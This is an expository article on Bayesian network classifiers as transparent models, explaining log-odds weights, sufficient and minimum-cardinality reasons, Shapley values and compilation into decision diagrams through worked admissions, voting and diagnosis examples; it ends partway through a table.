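# Conditional Gaussian and Bayesian network classifiers as transparent models for explaining predictions

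## What a Bayesian network classifier is, and three ways to check an explanation

A Bayesian network classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes (ill or healthy, likely or unlikely to repay a loan) using a probability model that a person can draw. The drawing shows which quantities depend on which, and a set of numbers gives the strength of each dependence. The simplest version dates from 1960. The conditional Gaussian classifier handles continuous measurements such as blood pressure, describing each with a bell curve whose centre shifts with the class and with other measurements. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees now do much of the classification in use, but both are hard to interpret. Advocates of Bayesian networks recommend them where someone has to explain a prediction because, they argue, anyone can check the explanation against the model.

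### Probabilities on a graph

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. *Bayesian networks for interpretable machine learning and optimization* (Mihaljević, Bielza and Larrañaga, 2021) uses a small hypothetical model of dementia with five yes-or-no variables: whether a patient is 65 or older, has neuronal atrophy (wasting of nerve cells), has had a stroke, has dementia and has paralysis. The probability of paralysis is 11% with no information about the patient and 75% given a stroke.

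Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability round. A doctor may know how common a symptom is among the ill and want to know how likely illness is given the symptom:

P(illness | symptom) = P(symptom | illness) × P(illness) / P(symptom)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have the illness, 9 of those 10 show the symptom, and 99 of the 990 healthy patients show it too. Then 108 patients show the symptom and 9 of them are ill, so the probability of illness given the symptom is about 8%.

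A full list of probabilities for every combination of n yes-or-no variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 31 for five variables and more than a billion for thirty. A Bayesian network shortens the list with a directed acyclic graph, a set of points, one for each variable, joined by arrows in which no route along the arrows leads back to its start. If an arrow runs from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second. In the dementia model, arrows run from age to atrophy and to stroke, from atrophy and stroke to dementia, and from stroke to paralysis.

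The missing arrows matter as much as the ones on the page. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, learning one of the two does not change the probability of the other. Older patients in the model have dementia at a different rate from younger ones, but for a doctor who already knows about atrophy and stroke, age adds nothing. In any Bayesian network, each variable is independent in this way of everything that is not downstream of it, given its parents. The probability of a complete case is therefore a product with one factor per variable:

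P(age) × P(atrophy | age) × P(stroke | age) × P(dementia | atrophy, stroke) × P(paralysis | stroke)

This product, called the factorisation, needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 numbers instead of 31. Each has a plain meaning. For example, one is the 0.96 probability of dementia in a patient with both atrophy and a stroke, and another is the 0.10 probability in a patient with neither. An arrow records a dependence, not necessarily a cause. Mihaljević and colleagues warn that an arrow's direction can confuse untrained users when it has no causal meaning.

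### From naive Bayes to augmented networks

To make a classifier out of a network, one variable becomes the class c and the others become the features x₁, x₂ and so on. In the usual design the class is a parent of every feature, and the factorisation reads

P(x | c) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ, c)

where ∏ means "multiply over all the features" and the parents are those among the other features. The classifier multiplies this by P(c), the share of cases in class c, and picks the class with the largest result. Bayes' rule would also divide by P(x), but that number is the same for every class and cannot change the winner. There are broader definitions. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) puts the class at a root of the graph and the features among its leaves, and allows other variables in between.

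Classifiers of the usual design differ in the arrows they allow among features. Naive Bayes allows none, so its drawing is a star with the class at the centre. Bielza and Larrañaga (2014), in *Discrete Bayesian Network Classifiers*, give the form of it that lends itself best to explanation. With two classes, a and b, the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities) are a plain sum:

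log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = log [P(a) / P(b)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | a) / P(xᵢ | b)]

Σ means "add over all the features". The classifier picks a if the result is above zero and b if it is below. Each feature contributes a single term that anyone can look up. Pathfinder, an early system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, displayed such terms to explain why a finding favoured one diagnosis over another.

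Naive Bayes assumes that features are independent given the class, which is usually false. *Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt, 1997) gives the example of loan applications, where it makes little sense to ignore the links between age, education and income. It also gives a medical example from a diabetes data set. Suppose that among healthy patients a certain low glucose value and a certain low insulin value each have probability 0.05, but 60% of the healthy patients with the low insulin value also have the low glucose value. Naive Bayes multiplies 0.05 by 0.05 and gets 0.0025 for the two together. A network with an arrow from insulin to glucose multiplies 0.05 by 0.6 and gets 0.03, twelve times as much. Naive Bayes treats the two low values as separate evidence even though they often occur together, so an explanation based on its terms will double-count the evidence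 too.

Tree-augmented naive Bayes (TAN), which Friedman and colleagues introduced, lets each feature have one other feature as a parent in addition to the class. To build it, the program measures how much information each pair of features shares within a class, keeps the strongest links that form a tree, and points the arrows outward from one feature. This finds the best-fitting tree in time proportional to the number of cases times the square of the number of features. Network-augmented naive Bayes (BAN) allows any set of arrows among the features that contains no cycle. It can represent more dependencies than TAN, but finding the best set of arrows is intractable in general, so programs search for a good one.

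A person can still follow a TAN's prediction by eye. Mihaljević and colleagues show an example from a TAN that distinguishes two types of neuron. The probability of one type starts at 50%, rises to 62% when the user enters the neuron's total length, and reaches 93% after two more measurements.

Less restricted networks are not always more accurate. On 25 data sets, Friedman and colleagues found that TAN generally made fewer errors than naive Bayes, but networks with no fixed place for the class did significantly better than naive Bayes on six sets and significantly worse on six others. They did worse because the score that guided the search measured how well a network described all the variables together, and with many features the class had little effect on that score. Conversely, Bielza and Larrañaga note that naive Bayes often picks the right class even though its probabilities are poorly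 calibrated.

### Generative does not mean readable

All these models are generative classifiers, which describe how the features are distributed within each class and then apply Bayes' rule to get the probability of the class given the features. A discriminative classifier models that probability directly. Logistic regression, the standard example, also computes log-odds as a sum of feature terms. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) explains that naive Bayes ignores dependence between features, whereas logistic regression doesn't assume independence but fixes the form of the log-odds in advance.

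Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, found that the discriminative model has lower error with unlimited data, but the generative model may reach its own, higher error limit with much less data. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, looked for the same pattern in transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. They did not find it in one-layer models, but in twelve-layer models the generative versions did better when data were scarce.

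A generative model is useful for explanation because it models the features as well as the class, so it can show that a recommended change would produce a very unusual person. Logistic regression cannot do this. However, a generative model is not necessarily readable. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) built generative classifiers from large image and text generators. These outperformed discriminative classifiers on all five benchmarks in which the test data differ from the training data, but they are no easier to read than any other deep network. A Bayesian network is readable when its graph is small and its variables are meaningful.

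### The claim, and an older argument beside it

Explanations of single predictions come in several forms. An attribution gives each feature a number for its share in the prediction. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that the classifier would label differently, such as the same loan applicant with a higher income.

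In *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers*, Liao, Yoo and colleagues (2026) object that most counterfactual methods work on black-box models and derive explanations after training, from inputs and outputs alone. Such a method may produce a counterfactual in which someone gets more education without getting older. Worse, they write, the explanations "cannot be structurally verified against the model itself". They instead search for counterfactuals inside a conditional Gaussian classifier, whose graph and equations can be inspected. They count decision trees among the black boxes, which is odd, since a small tree is one of the easiest models to check.

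Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the broader case that decisions on bail, parole or medical treatment should use models people can understand directly, without a second model built to explain the first. Rudin's central argument is that a second model that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while one that matches it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell which explanations to trust.

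Agreement on predictions is not enough either, because a stand-in can reproduce a model's outputs while computing them differently. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race at all, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

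Rudin also calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth when the data are tables of meaningful features. The evidence includes a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes and predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. This was Rudin's view in 2018, and it has little bearing on images or text.

The argument about imperfect copies is strong against a stand-in for the whole model but weaker against a narrower claim. For example, "these four values settle the decision" can be exactly true of a large neural network without reproducing the rest of what the network computes. A counterfactual is even easier to check, because running the classifier once on the proposed input confirms or refutes it.

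### Three checks

Calling an explanation "verified" can mean at least three things. It may be true of the model, correctly describing what the classifier computes. It may fit the data, matching patterns among observed cases. Or it may be true of the world, describing real causes, so that someone who acts on it gets the expected result.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, showed how much the first two checks can disagree. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, a popular kind of attribution that averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could become known. One version breaks the correlations between features and gave body mass index zero, which is right for a model that never uses it.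 The other keeps the correlations and gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with waist size and the other features.

The right answer depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model uses. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the version that breaks correlations gave applicants the faster way to lower their predicted risk. The other version did better for disease research. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, it found more of the 40. The experimenters knew the causes only because they had simulated the response. In real data, this version would also credit a gene that merely accompanies a cause, so "fits the data" and "true of the world" must be kept separate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still uses the two-way division between model and data.

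An explanation's passing the check against the model is no evidence that it will pass the other two, because that check takes the model's numbers as given. If someone trains naive Bayes on medical records with randomly shuffled class labels, the classifier is worthless, but every term in its log-odds can still be read, and an explanation that reports those terms correctly is true of the model.

*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) provides a less extreme case. It restricts the arrows in a network of environmental data to keep the network simple and close to how experts compute the quality index. The mean log-likelihood (a measure of how probable the model makes the observed cases, where higher is better) was −137.89 with the restriction and −123.35 without it. Explanations can be equally faithful to either network, even though the unrestricted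 one describes the data better.

A good fit also doesn't establish what causes what. A bank's model might have approved a loan if the applicant had two fewer open accounts, and plenty of real applicants might have that profile, yet closing accounts might not make anyone more likely to repay. Liao and colleagues' claim of verifiability is about the model, and they do not assume that their classifier captures real causes. They leave the causal validity of their counterfactuals to later tests and warn that some counterfactuals may fall where real cases are rare.

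Anyone who has a trained neural network's weights can in principle check any statement about what it computes, because the network is a fixed list of arithmetic steps. But the check can take too much computation to be practical. Proving a sufficient reason by brute force means trying every combination of the remaining features, which takes about a million runs for 20 yes-or-no features and about 10³⁰ for 100. Faster methods exploit the model's structure, and they exist for tree ensembles as well as for graphs.

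Bayesian networks can require heavy computation too. When every feature is observed, a prediction from a network like those above takes one short product per class, but exact calculation in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The same is true of calculating exact Shapley values, which involves all 2ᵖ subsets of p features, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). Secrecy is a separate obstacle to transparency. Rudin counts a proprietary model as a black box however simple it is, so a Bayesian network that a company keeps secret would be one too.

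Mihaljević and colleagues say that a person can reason through a Bayesian network as a whole only if it is not excessively large. A conditional Gaussian TAN with two classes and 32 features, a size that Liao and colleagues use, has 31 arrows among the features and 190 numbers defining its bell curves. A computer can instantly check an explanation against all of them, but few people could do so by reading them.

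## Exact reasons from a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses a naive Bayes classifier that decides whether a university should admit a student as its running example. The classifier has four yes-or-no features: work experience (W), being a first-time applicant (F), passing the entrance exam (E) and having the expected grades (G). There are only 16 possible inputs, so a reader can check every claim about the classifier by hand.

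The classifier starts by assigning each applicant a probability of 0.30 of belonging to the "admit" class. It then updates this probability using the four features and admits the applicant if the result is at least 0.50. Each feature has a false positive rate, which is the share of students in the "reject" class who have the feature, and a false negative rate, which is the share of students in the "admit" class who lack it.

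### From error rates to log-odds

In the admit class 96% of students have work experience, and in the reject class 10% do, so having it multiplies the odds of admission by 0.96/0.10 = 9.6. This adds ln 9.6 = 2.26 to the log-odds. Lacking it multiplies the odds by 0.04/0.90, which adds −3.11 to the log-odds. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of the table. The last column is the difference between the two contributions, calculated before rounding.

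| Feature | False positive rate | False negative rate | Log-odds if present | Log-odds if absent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience (W) | 0.10 | 0.04 | +2.26 | −3.11 | 5.38 |
| First application (F) | 0.20 | 0.30 | +1.25 | −0.98 | 2.23 |
| Entrance exam (E) | 0.15 | 0.60 | +0.98 | −0.35 | 1.33 |
| Grades (G) | 0.11 | 0.03 | +2.18 | −3.39 | 5.57 |

The prior probability of 0.30 contributes log(0.30/0.70) = −0.85. For an applicant with all four features, the total is

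−0.85 + 2.26 + 1.25 + 0.98 + 2.18 = 5.82

which means odds of about 339 to 1, or a probability of 0.9971. The threshold of 0.50 corresponds to log-odds of zero, so this applicant is well clear of it. An applicant with none of the four ends up at −8.68, a probability of 0.0002.

The rates in the table are invented, and an odd one has 60% of the students who belong in the admit class failing the entrance exam. This is why passing the exam counts for less than applying for the first time.

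Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, call each of these contributions a weight of evidence. The idea is much older than current work on explaining classifiers. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) associates it mainly with I. J. Good, who popularised it in a long series of works. Pathfinder displayed weights of this kind to explain its medical diagnoses.

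Weights of evidence can always be added, as long as each weight is calculated given the earlier evidence. In most models, the weight of good grades would therefore depend on whether the program had already counted work experience. In naive Bayes, earlier evidence doesn't affect the weight of later evidence, so each feature value has one fixed weight.

### Sufficient reasons and minimum-cardinality explanations

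The sum gives each feature's contribution, but it doesn't directly show the applicant which features were enough for admission. Shih and colleagues define two kinds of explanation for this purpose.

A prime-implicant explanation is the same as a sufficient reason. It is "smallest" only in the sense that removing any one value would leave the decision no longer guaranteed, so one decision can have several sufficient reasons of different lengths.

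The applicant with all four features has three:

- **WG:** with work experience and good grades but neither of the other features, the probability is still 0.9057.
- **WFE:** without good grades, the other three features give 0.5642.
- **FEG:** without work experience, the other three give 0.6105.

No other pair is enough, as the best, a first application with good grades, reaches only 0.2933. These checks cover every case because the classifier is monotone, meaning that gaining a feature never lowers an applicant's chances. If WG is enough for an applicant who lacks both F and E, it is enough for every applicant who has W and G.

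A minimum-cardinality explanation of an admission is the set of positive features left after removing as many as possible without changing the decision. For this applicant, the only such set is W and G. For a rejection, one grants as many missing features as possible while the student stays rejected. A student with only good grades has a 0.0426 probability of admission, and there are two explanations for the rejection. One is that the student would have been rejected even after passing the exam, and the other is that the student would have been rejected even as a first-time applicant.

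Shih and colleagues prove that in a monotone classifier, the minimum-cardinality explanations match the shortest sufficient reasons. For the applicant with all four features, the sufficient reasons WFE and FEG are longer than WG, so no minimum-cardinality explanation matches them.

A sufficient reason guarantees the decision but not the classifier's confidence in it. The applicant's probability is 0.9971, but WFE alone guarantees only 0.5642. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, studied this gap in boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They found that ordinary sufficient reasons often guarantee much less confidence than the model has in its prediction for the actual case. They let the user set a minimum confidence that a reason must guarantee, which made the reasons only slightly longer.

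Conversely, the probabilities can change while the reasons stay the same. Chan and Darwiche derived a formula for how far the prior of a naive Bayes classifier can move before any decision changes. In the admissions example, the prior can be anywhere from about 0.25 to just under 0.51. Changing it within that range changes every applicant's probability, but all 16 decisions and all the sufficient reasons stay the same.

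### Why sorting is enough

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that finding a sufficient reason in a two-class naive Bayes classifier doesn't require a brute-force search.

Their method starts from the gaps in the table. For an applicant who has all four features, each gap is the loss in log-odds if that feature were absent. The losses are 5.57 for grades, 5.38 for work experience, 2.23 for a first application and 1.33 for the exam, about 14.50 in all. The applicant is 5.82 above the threshold, so without any of the four features they would be 14.50 − 5.82 = 8.68 below it.

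Fixing a feature at its actual value rules out its loss. To guarantee admission, the fixed features' losses must total more than 8.68. The algorithm fixes the feature with the largest loss first and continues down the list until the total is high enough. Grades alone give 5.57, and adding work experience brings the total to 10.94, so the algorithm stops and returns WG. The excess of 2.26 is the log-odds of admission in the worst remaining case, and it corresponds to the 0.9057 above.

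No shorter reason can exist. Every feature adds one to the length of the explanation, whatever its loss, so if the sum of the k largest losses is too small, the sum for any other k features is too small as well. Here the largest loss is 5.57, which is not enough for any single feature to guarantee admission. The argument would fail if features counted unequally, for example if they were medical tests with different prices and the aim was to find the cheapest sufficient set. Finding that set is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

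A similar procedure lists all the reasons. It goes through the features in order of loss and tries first including each one, then leaving it out. It stops going down a branch when the total passes 8.68, or when the features still to come could not lift it that far. For the applicant:

1. Including G and W gives 10.94, so WG is a reason.
2. Including G without W leaves F and E, which bring the total to 9.13, so FEG is a reason.
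3. Leaving out G leaves W, F and E, which total 8.94, so WFE is a reason.
4. Leaving out both G and W leaves at most 3.56, so the search ends.

Every feature in these sets is needed. The total was too low without the last feature added, which has the smallest loss in the set, so removing any other feature would also leave the total too low.

The same arithmetic works when we require more confidence. Guaranteeing a probability of 0.95 means requiring log-odds of 2.94 instead of zero, which raises the required total from 8.68 to 11.62. Grades and work experience are no longer enough, and the shortest reason becomes WFG. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, apply this idea to linear classifiers that abstain when a case is too uncertain. Sorting still finds the shortest reason for a definite decision. To explain an abstention, however, the fixed features must keep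 the score between two limits. One feature may help more with the upper limit and another with the lower, so Fernandes and Rocha use integer programming, a general optimisation method that can be slow in the worst case.

Continuous features need one more assumption, because a possible loss is finite only if the feature has a worst value. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore give each continuous feature in a linear classifier a lower and an upper bound. Wider bounds mean larger possible losses and often longer reasons, so the explanation depends partly on the choice of bounds.

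Marques-Silva and colleagues tested the method on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 data sets, explaining 94,174 cases with a limit of one million reasons per case. No case took more than 12 seconds. The older approach, which Shih and colleagues used, first converts the whole classifier into a decision diagram, and that conversion is NP-hard even for naive Bayes. An existing tool that takes this approach converted only 9 of the 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

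The average case had more than 29,000 sufficient reasons. Each is correct, but a bank or university that shows an applicant only one could have picked it to suit its own interests.

### The comparison with Anchor and SHAP

Marques-Silva and colleagues also used their complete lists to judge two popular post-hoc methods, Anchor and SHAP. Anchor samples inputs to find a set of feature values that very probably keeps the prediction the same. SHAP estimates Shapley values.

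The comparison used two data sets, Adult (census records) and Spambase (emails). For each case, the program listed every sufficient reason and counted how often each feature appeared in them. If Anchor's explanation had four features, the researchers checked how many were among the four most common. For SHAP, they compared its five highest-ranked features with the five most common ones.

Anchor and SHAP usually picked out many of the common features, but in more than 2,000 cases Anchor's explanation contained none of them. Anchor averaged 1.55 seconds per explanation and SHAP averaged 99.58 seconds, while the sorting method took at most a few tens of microseconds.

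The overlap measure is weak evidence about whether an explanation is correct. In the admissions example, each of the four features appears in exactly two of the three reasons, so the measure would rank them equally, even though the possible loss for grades is four times that for the exam. Marques-Silva and colleagues call the measure a heuristic and treat a lack of overlap as a reason for less trust. Checking whether Anchor's features fix the decision would be a more direct test, and in naive Bayes this only requires adding up their possible losses.

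The speed advantage over Anchor is more convincing, and Fernandes and Rocha found it again with logistic regression. On images of handwritten threes and eights, with 784 pixels each, their method took an average of 23 milliseconds to explain a definite decision, while Anchor took more than four minutes. Anchor's explanations were shorter, but Anchor does not guarantee that they determine the decision.

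The SHAP timing reflects the use of a general-purpose program on a model that doesn't need it. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) uses an exact formula for naive Bayes with two classes. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution to the log-odds minus its average contribution over a reference population. If applicants are distributed as the admissions model implies, 35.8% have work experience, and the average contribution of that feature is −1.19. Its Shapley value for the applicant with all four features is then 2.26 − (−1.19) = 3.45. The values for the other features are 3.52 for grades, 1.45 for a first application and 1.03 for the exam.

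Work experience has the largest weight of evidence, 2.26 compared with 2.18 for grades, but grades have the larger Shapley value and the larger possible loss. The rankings differ because the weight of evidence compares having the feature with not knowing whether the applicant has it, the Shapley value compares the applicant with the average one, and the possible loss compares having the feature with lacking it. All three describe the model correctly, so anyone who calls a feature "the most important" should say which comparison they used. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) uses "weight of evidence" for a different quantity, which compares the classifier's output with its average output over all values of the feature.

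### Sixteen votes, and an objection

Shih and colleagues also explained a classifier trained on real data, the votes of members of the US House of Representatives on 16 issues. The classifier predicts whether a member is a Republican or a Democrat with 91.0% accuracy. They converted it into a 630-node decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that checks the votes in a fixed order and merges branches that lead to the same decisions.

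One Republican in the data voted yes on seven issues and no on nine. The classifier got the party right, and there are 30 sufficient reasons for its decision. The two shortest contain nine votes each. One of these combines yes votes on a freeze on physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, the right to sue under the Superfund law and crime with no votes on the budget resolution, a ban on anti-satellite tests, aid to the Nicaraguan Contras, the MX missile and duty-free exports. Over all possible voting records, the classifier has 506 sufficient reasons:

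| Votes in the reason | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | 35 | 308 | 143 | 19 | 1 |

No set of fewer than nine votes ever settles the decision.

The same Republican also has five minimum-cardinality explanations, each with only three yes votes. One consists of the votes on physicians' fees, El Salvador and crime. It looks far easier to use than a list of nine votes, but the three votes are not sufficient on their own. The member could have switched the other four yes votes to no and still been classified as a Republican, as long as the nine original no votes stayed the same. A yes vote can point to either party, so this classifier is not monotone and the two kinds of explanation no longer match.

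Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, argue that even models reputed to be interpretable need explaining. They call a model comprehensible only if a person can find a sufficient reason with no superfluous conditions just by inspecting the model. Their evidence comes from decision trees and decision lists (ordered if-then rules). In one tree for tic-tac-toe, the path to a prediction tests five features, but two of them are enough to determine the prediction. On the data sets with the most redundancy, an explanation that gave the whole path would include about 60% unnecessary conditions on average for one type of tree, and about 50% for decision lists.

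The voting classifier would fail by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's standard, although they did not test naive Bayes. Nobody could find the 30 reasons by looking at a diagram with 630 nodes or a table with two weights for each of 16 votes.

A reader may want to know more about a decision than a sufficient reason for it. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) derives one weight per feature for naive Bayes, so a reader can confirm the predicted party by adding 16 numbers to the prior. Even finding a shortest sufficient reason takes only subtraction, sorting and a running total, which a patient person could do on paper for 16 votes. Decision lists are much harder to analyze. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that just deciding whether some change of features would alter a decision list's prediction is NP-complete.

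As the objection says, someone has to compute the reasons, but in naive Bayes the computation is easy to follow and check. The length of the reasons is a harder problem. In *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2022) found that sufficient reasons averaged 6.8 of 13 features on Adult and 12.1 of 37 on a chess data set. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) points out that 12 features is more than the seven, give or take two, that people can hold in mind.

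Izza and Marques-Silva shorten the reasons by accepting a set of feature values that keeps the decision the same for, for example, 95% of the combinations of the other features, rather than all of them. On the Adult dataset, when they aimed for at most four features, this cut the average length from 6.8 features to 3.9, and the shorter sets kept the decision for 96.9% of combinations on average.

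These percentages count every combination equally, however rare it is among real people. In the admissions example, the classifier admits applicants with good grades in five of the eight combinations of the other features, or 62.5%. When the combinations are weighted by the model's own probabilities, it admits about 79% of applicants with good grades. This second figure assumes that the features are independent within each class. If they are not, the 79% may be wrong, but WG is still a sufficient reason for the classifier's decision.

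## Turning a network with hidden variables into a logical formula

Sorting works for naive Bayes because each feature value has a fixed weight. Many Bayesian network classifiers also contain hidden variables, which lie between the class and the features and have unknown values when a case is classified. For example, a disease might cause an unobserved condition that affects two test results. The results then provide overlapping evidence, so the weight of one depends on the other.

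*Explaining Classifiers* (Shih, 2019) gives a network small enough to check by hand. It has two equally likely classes, "yes" and "no", and four yes-or-no features, A, G, F and M. A depends directly on the class, while G, F and M depend on the class only through two hidden variables, one of which affects both F and M.

Learning that M is absent, and nothing else, lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 0.40. For someone who already knows that F is present, the same news lowers them by only 0.16. Now take a case with G and F present and A and M absent. Adding up the weights that the four features have on their own gives

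−0.29 + 0.11 + 0.45 − 0.40 = −0.13

which means "no". The full calculation, which averages over the hidden variables, gives +0.10, a 52% probability of "yes". The simple sum gets the decision wrong, and sorting the features by possible loss is no use either, because the losses have no fixed sizes.

The decisions themselves are much simpler than the probabilities. Of the 16 possible inputs, the classifier labels seven "yes", and they are exactly the ones that satisfy

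F and (A or G or M)

This is the class formula, a logical condition that is true of exactly the cases in the class. Producing this formula from a classifier is called compilation. The formula makes explanations easy to find. For instance, if all four features are present, each sufficient reason consists of F and one of the other three.

### Decision diagrams

In 2003, Chan and Darwiche presented a way to compile a naive Bayes classifier without listing every input. They convert the classifier into an ordered decision diagram, the kind of flowchart that Shih and colleagues later used for the congressional votes. Shih's example has five decision points, compared with 15 in a full tree of questions.

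The saving comes from merging branches. In the university admissions example, suppose a program has checked work experience, first application and the entrance exam, and only grades remain. Good grades add 2.18 to the log-odds and poor grades subtract 3.39. Any applicant whose running total is at least −2.18 but below 3.39 is therefore admitted with good grades and rejected with poor ones. Four of the eight combinations of the first three features fall in this range. Although their totals differ, the program can send all four to the same point in the diagram, where it checks only grades.

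Chan and Darwiche store a range like this for every point in the diagram, so a new branch can join an existing point whenever its total falls in that point's range. They prove that the diagram for n yes-or-no features has at most on the order of 2^(n/2) points. For 40 features that is about a million, compared with about a trillion possible inputs. The number of points is limited because few features have been checked near the top, so their values can combine in only a few ways, and few features remain near the bottom, so the decision can depend on them in only a few ways.

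No method is likely to be fast for every classifier, because compiling even naive Bayes into such a diagram is NP-hard. Shih and colleagues prove this with the partition problem, which is deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For the list 1, 2, 3, the corresponding naive Bayes classifier has an even prior and one feature for each number. A feature adds its number to the log-odds if present and subtracts it if absent. Two of the eight possible inputs have a total of exactly zero, because 1 + 2 = 3. Three have a total above zero and three below.

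If no equal split exists, no input totals zero, and exactly half the inputs total more than zero, because reversing every feature reverses the sign of the total. Counting the inputs above zero therefore answers the partition problem, and a decision diagram makes that count easy. A compiler that was fast for all naive Bayes classifiers would therefore solve the partition problem quickly, which is believed to be impossible.

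The diagram can also be too large to write down. Chubarian and Turán, in *Interpretability of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, cite a proof that exact diagrams of some naive Bayes classifiers must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of features. They show that for TAN classifiers with yes-or-no features, a diagram of manageable size can approximate the classifier as closely as the user likes. However, they measure the error over cases to which the model assigns high probability. For an unusual person, a reason drawn from the approximate diagram could be false of the original classifier, so such reasons lack the guarantee that justified compiling the classifier.

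### Settling a case before all its features are known

Hidden variables make merging harder because the program can no longer summarize a half-finished case with a single running total. It must also track how likely each state of the hidden variables is in combination with each class. Shih and colleagues' first method for such networks covered only those shaped like a tree, and its bound on the size of the diagram was 2 to the power 3n/4 for n features, or about a billion for 40 features. *Compiling Bayesian Network Classifiers into Decision Graphs* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2019) extended the method to networks of any shape. Their program handles the features in blocks, and a single hidden variable has to separate each block from the ones that follow.

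Yaofang Zhang and Adnan Darwiche remove that restriction in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (March 2026). They arrange the features in a "feature tree", part of a structure that programs already use to calculate probabilities in Bayesian networks. At suitable points in the tree, a group of hidden variables separates the features already checked from the rest. Once the states of those variables are known, the remaining features provide no further information about the class.

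Write u for the values checked so far, v for the values of the remaining features, and s for a joint state of the separating hidden variables. Then

P(yes, u, v) − P(no, u, v) = Σ [P(yes, u, s) − P(no, u, s)] × P(v | s)

where the sum is over all the states s. The remaining features appear only in the last factor, which is a probability and so can't be negative. If every difference in square brackets is positive, "yes" wins whatever the remaining features turn out to be. If none is positive, "yes" cannot win. The program needs to continue only when the signs are mixed.

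In Shih's network, suppose A and F are present, G is absent and M is unknown. The hidden variable that separates M from the rest has two states, and the difference is +0.036 for one state and +0.002 for the other. Both are positive, so the answer is "yes" whether M is present or absent.

The test can miss cases that are already settled. With G and F present and A absent, the answer is also "yes" whatever M is, but the differences have mixed signs (+0.013 and −0.0003), so the program goes on to try both values of M. This takes longer but doesn't cause an error.

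The saving is trivial when only one feature is left, but with 15 yes-or-no features left and three yes-or-no hidden variables separating them, checking eight differences could decide 32,768 cases at once. For more than two classes, the program compares the class of interest with each other class. The class of interest is predicted if all the differences are positive in every comparison, and ruled out if none is positive in at least one comparison.

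The program collects the cases that fall outside a class and then negates the result. This gives a circuit, a formula built from "and" and "or" in which repeated parts are stored only once. In this kind of circuit, the alternatives joined by an "or" never share a feature, so a single pass is enough to extract the reasons for a decision.

### Reasons for a diagnosis

Zhang and Darwiche illustrate the result with a made-up network that diagnoses one of three types of disease, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The disease affects two hidden conditions, which affect three features. The features are a CT scan, which is positive or negative, and heart rate and blood pressure, which are each low, normal or high, so there are 18 possible patients. The classifier diagnoses type 2 for a patient with high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate.

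The complete reason for a decision, which Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, introduced, joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". For this patient, it is

blood pressure high, and (heart rate normal or scan positive)

It is the most general condition that guarantees the diagnosis and refers only to the patient's actual values. It contains two sufficient reasons: high blood pressure with a normal heart rate, and high blood pressure with a positive scan.

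The same condition can be read as two requirements, that blood pressure is high and that the heart rate is normal or the scan is positive. Each requirement is a necessary reason. This use of the term comes from *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022). Darwiche and Hirth had used it more narrowly, for a sufficient reason when there is only one.

Whether breaking a requirement changes the diagnosis depends on how it is broken. The diagnosis would change if the patient's blood pressure were normal instead of high, but it would still be type 2 if the blood pressure were low. An explanation that gives "high blood pressure" as the reason is true but leaves this out.

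Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, solve the problem with general reasons, which can refer to sets of values. The patient's general reason is that blood pressure is low or high, and that either the heart rate is normal or high, or the scan is positive and blood pressure is high. The explanations that follow from it are more informative:

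| | Using only the patient's values | Using sets of values |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reasons | Blood pressure high and heart rate normal | Blood pressure low or high, and heart rate normal or high |
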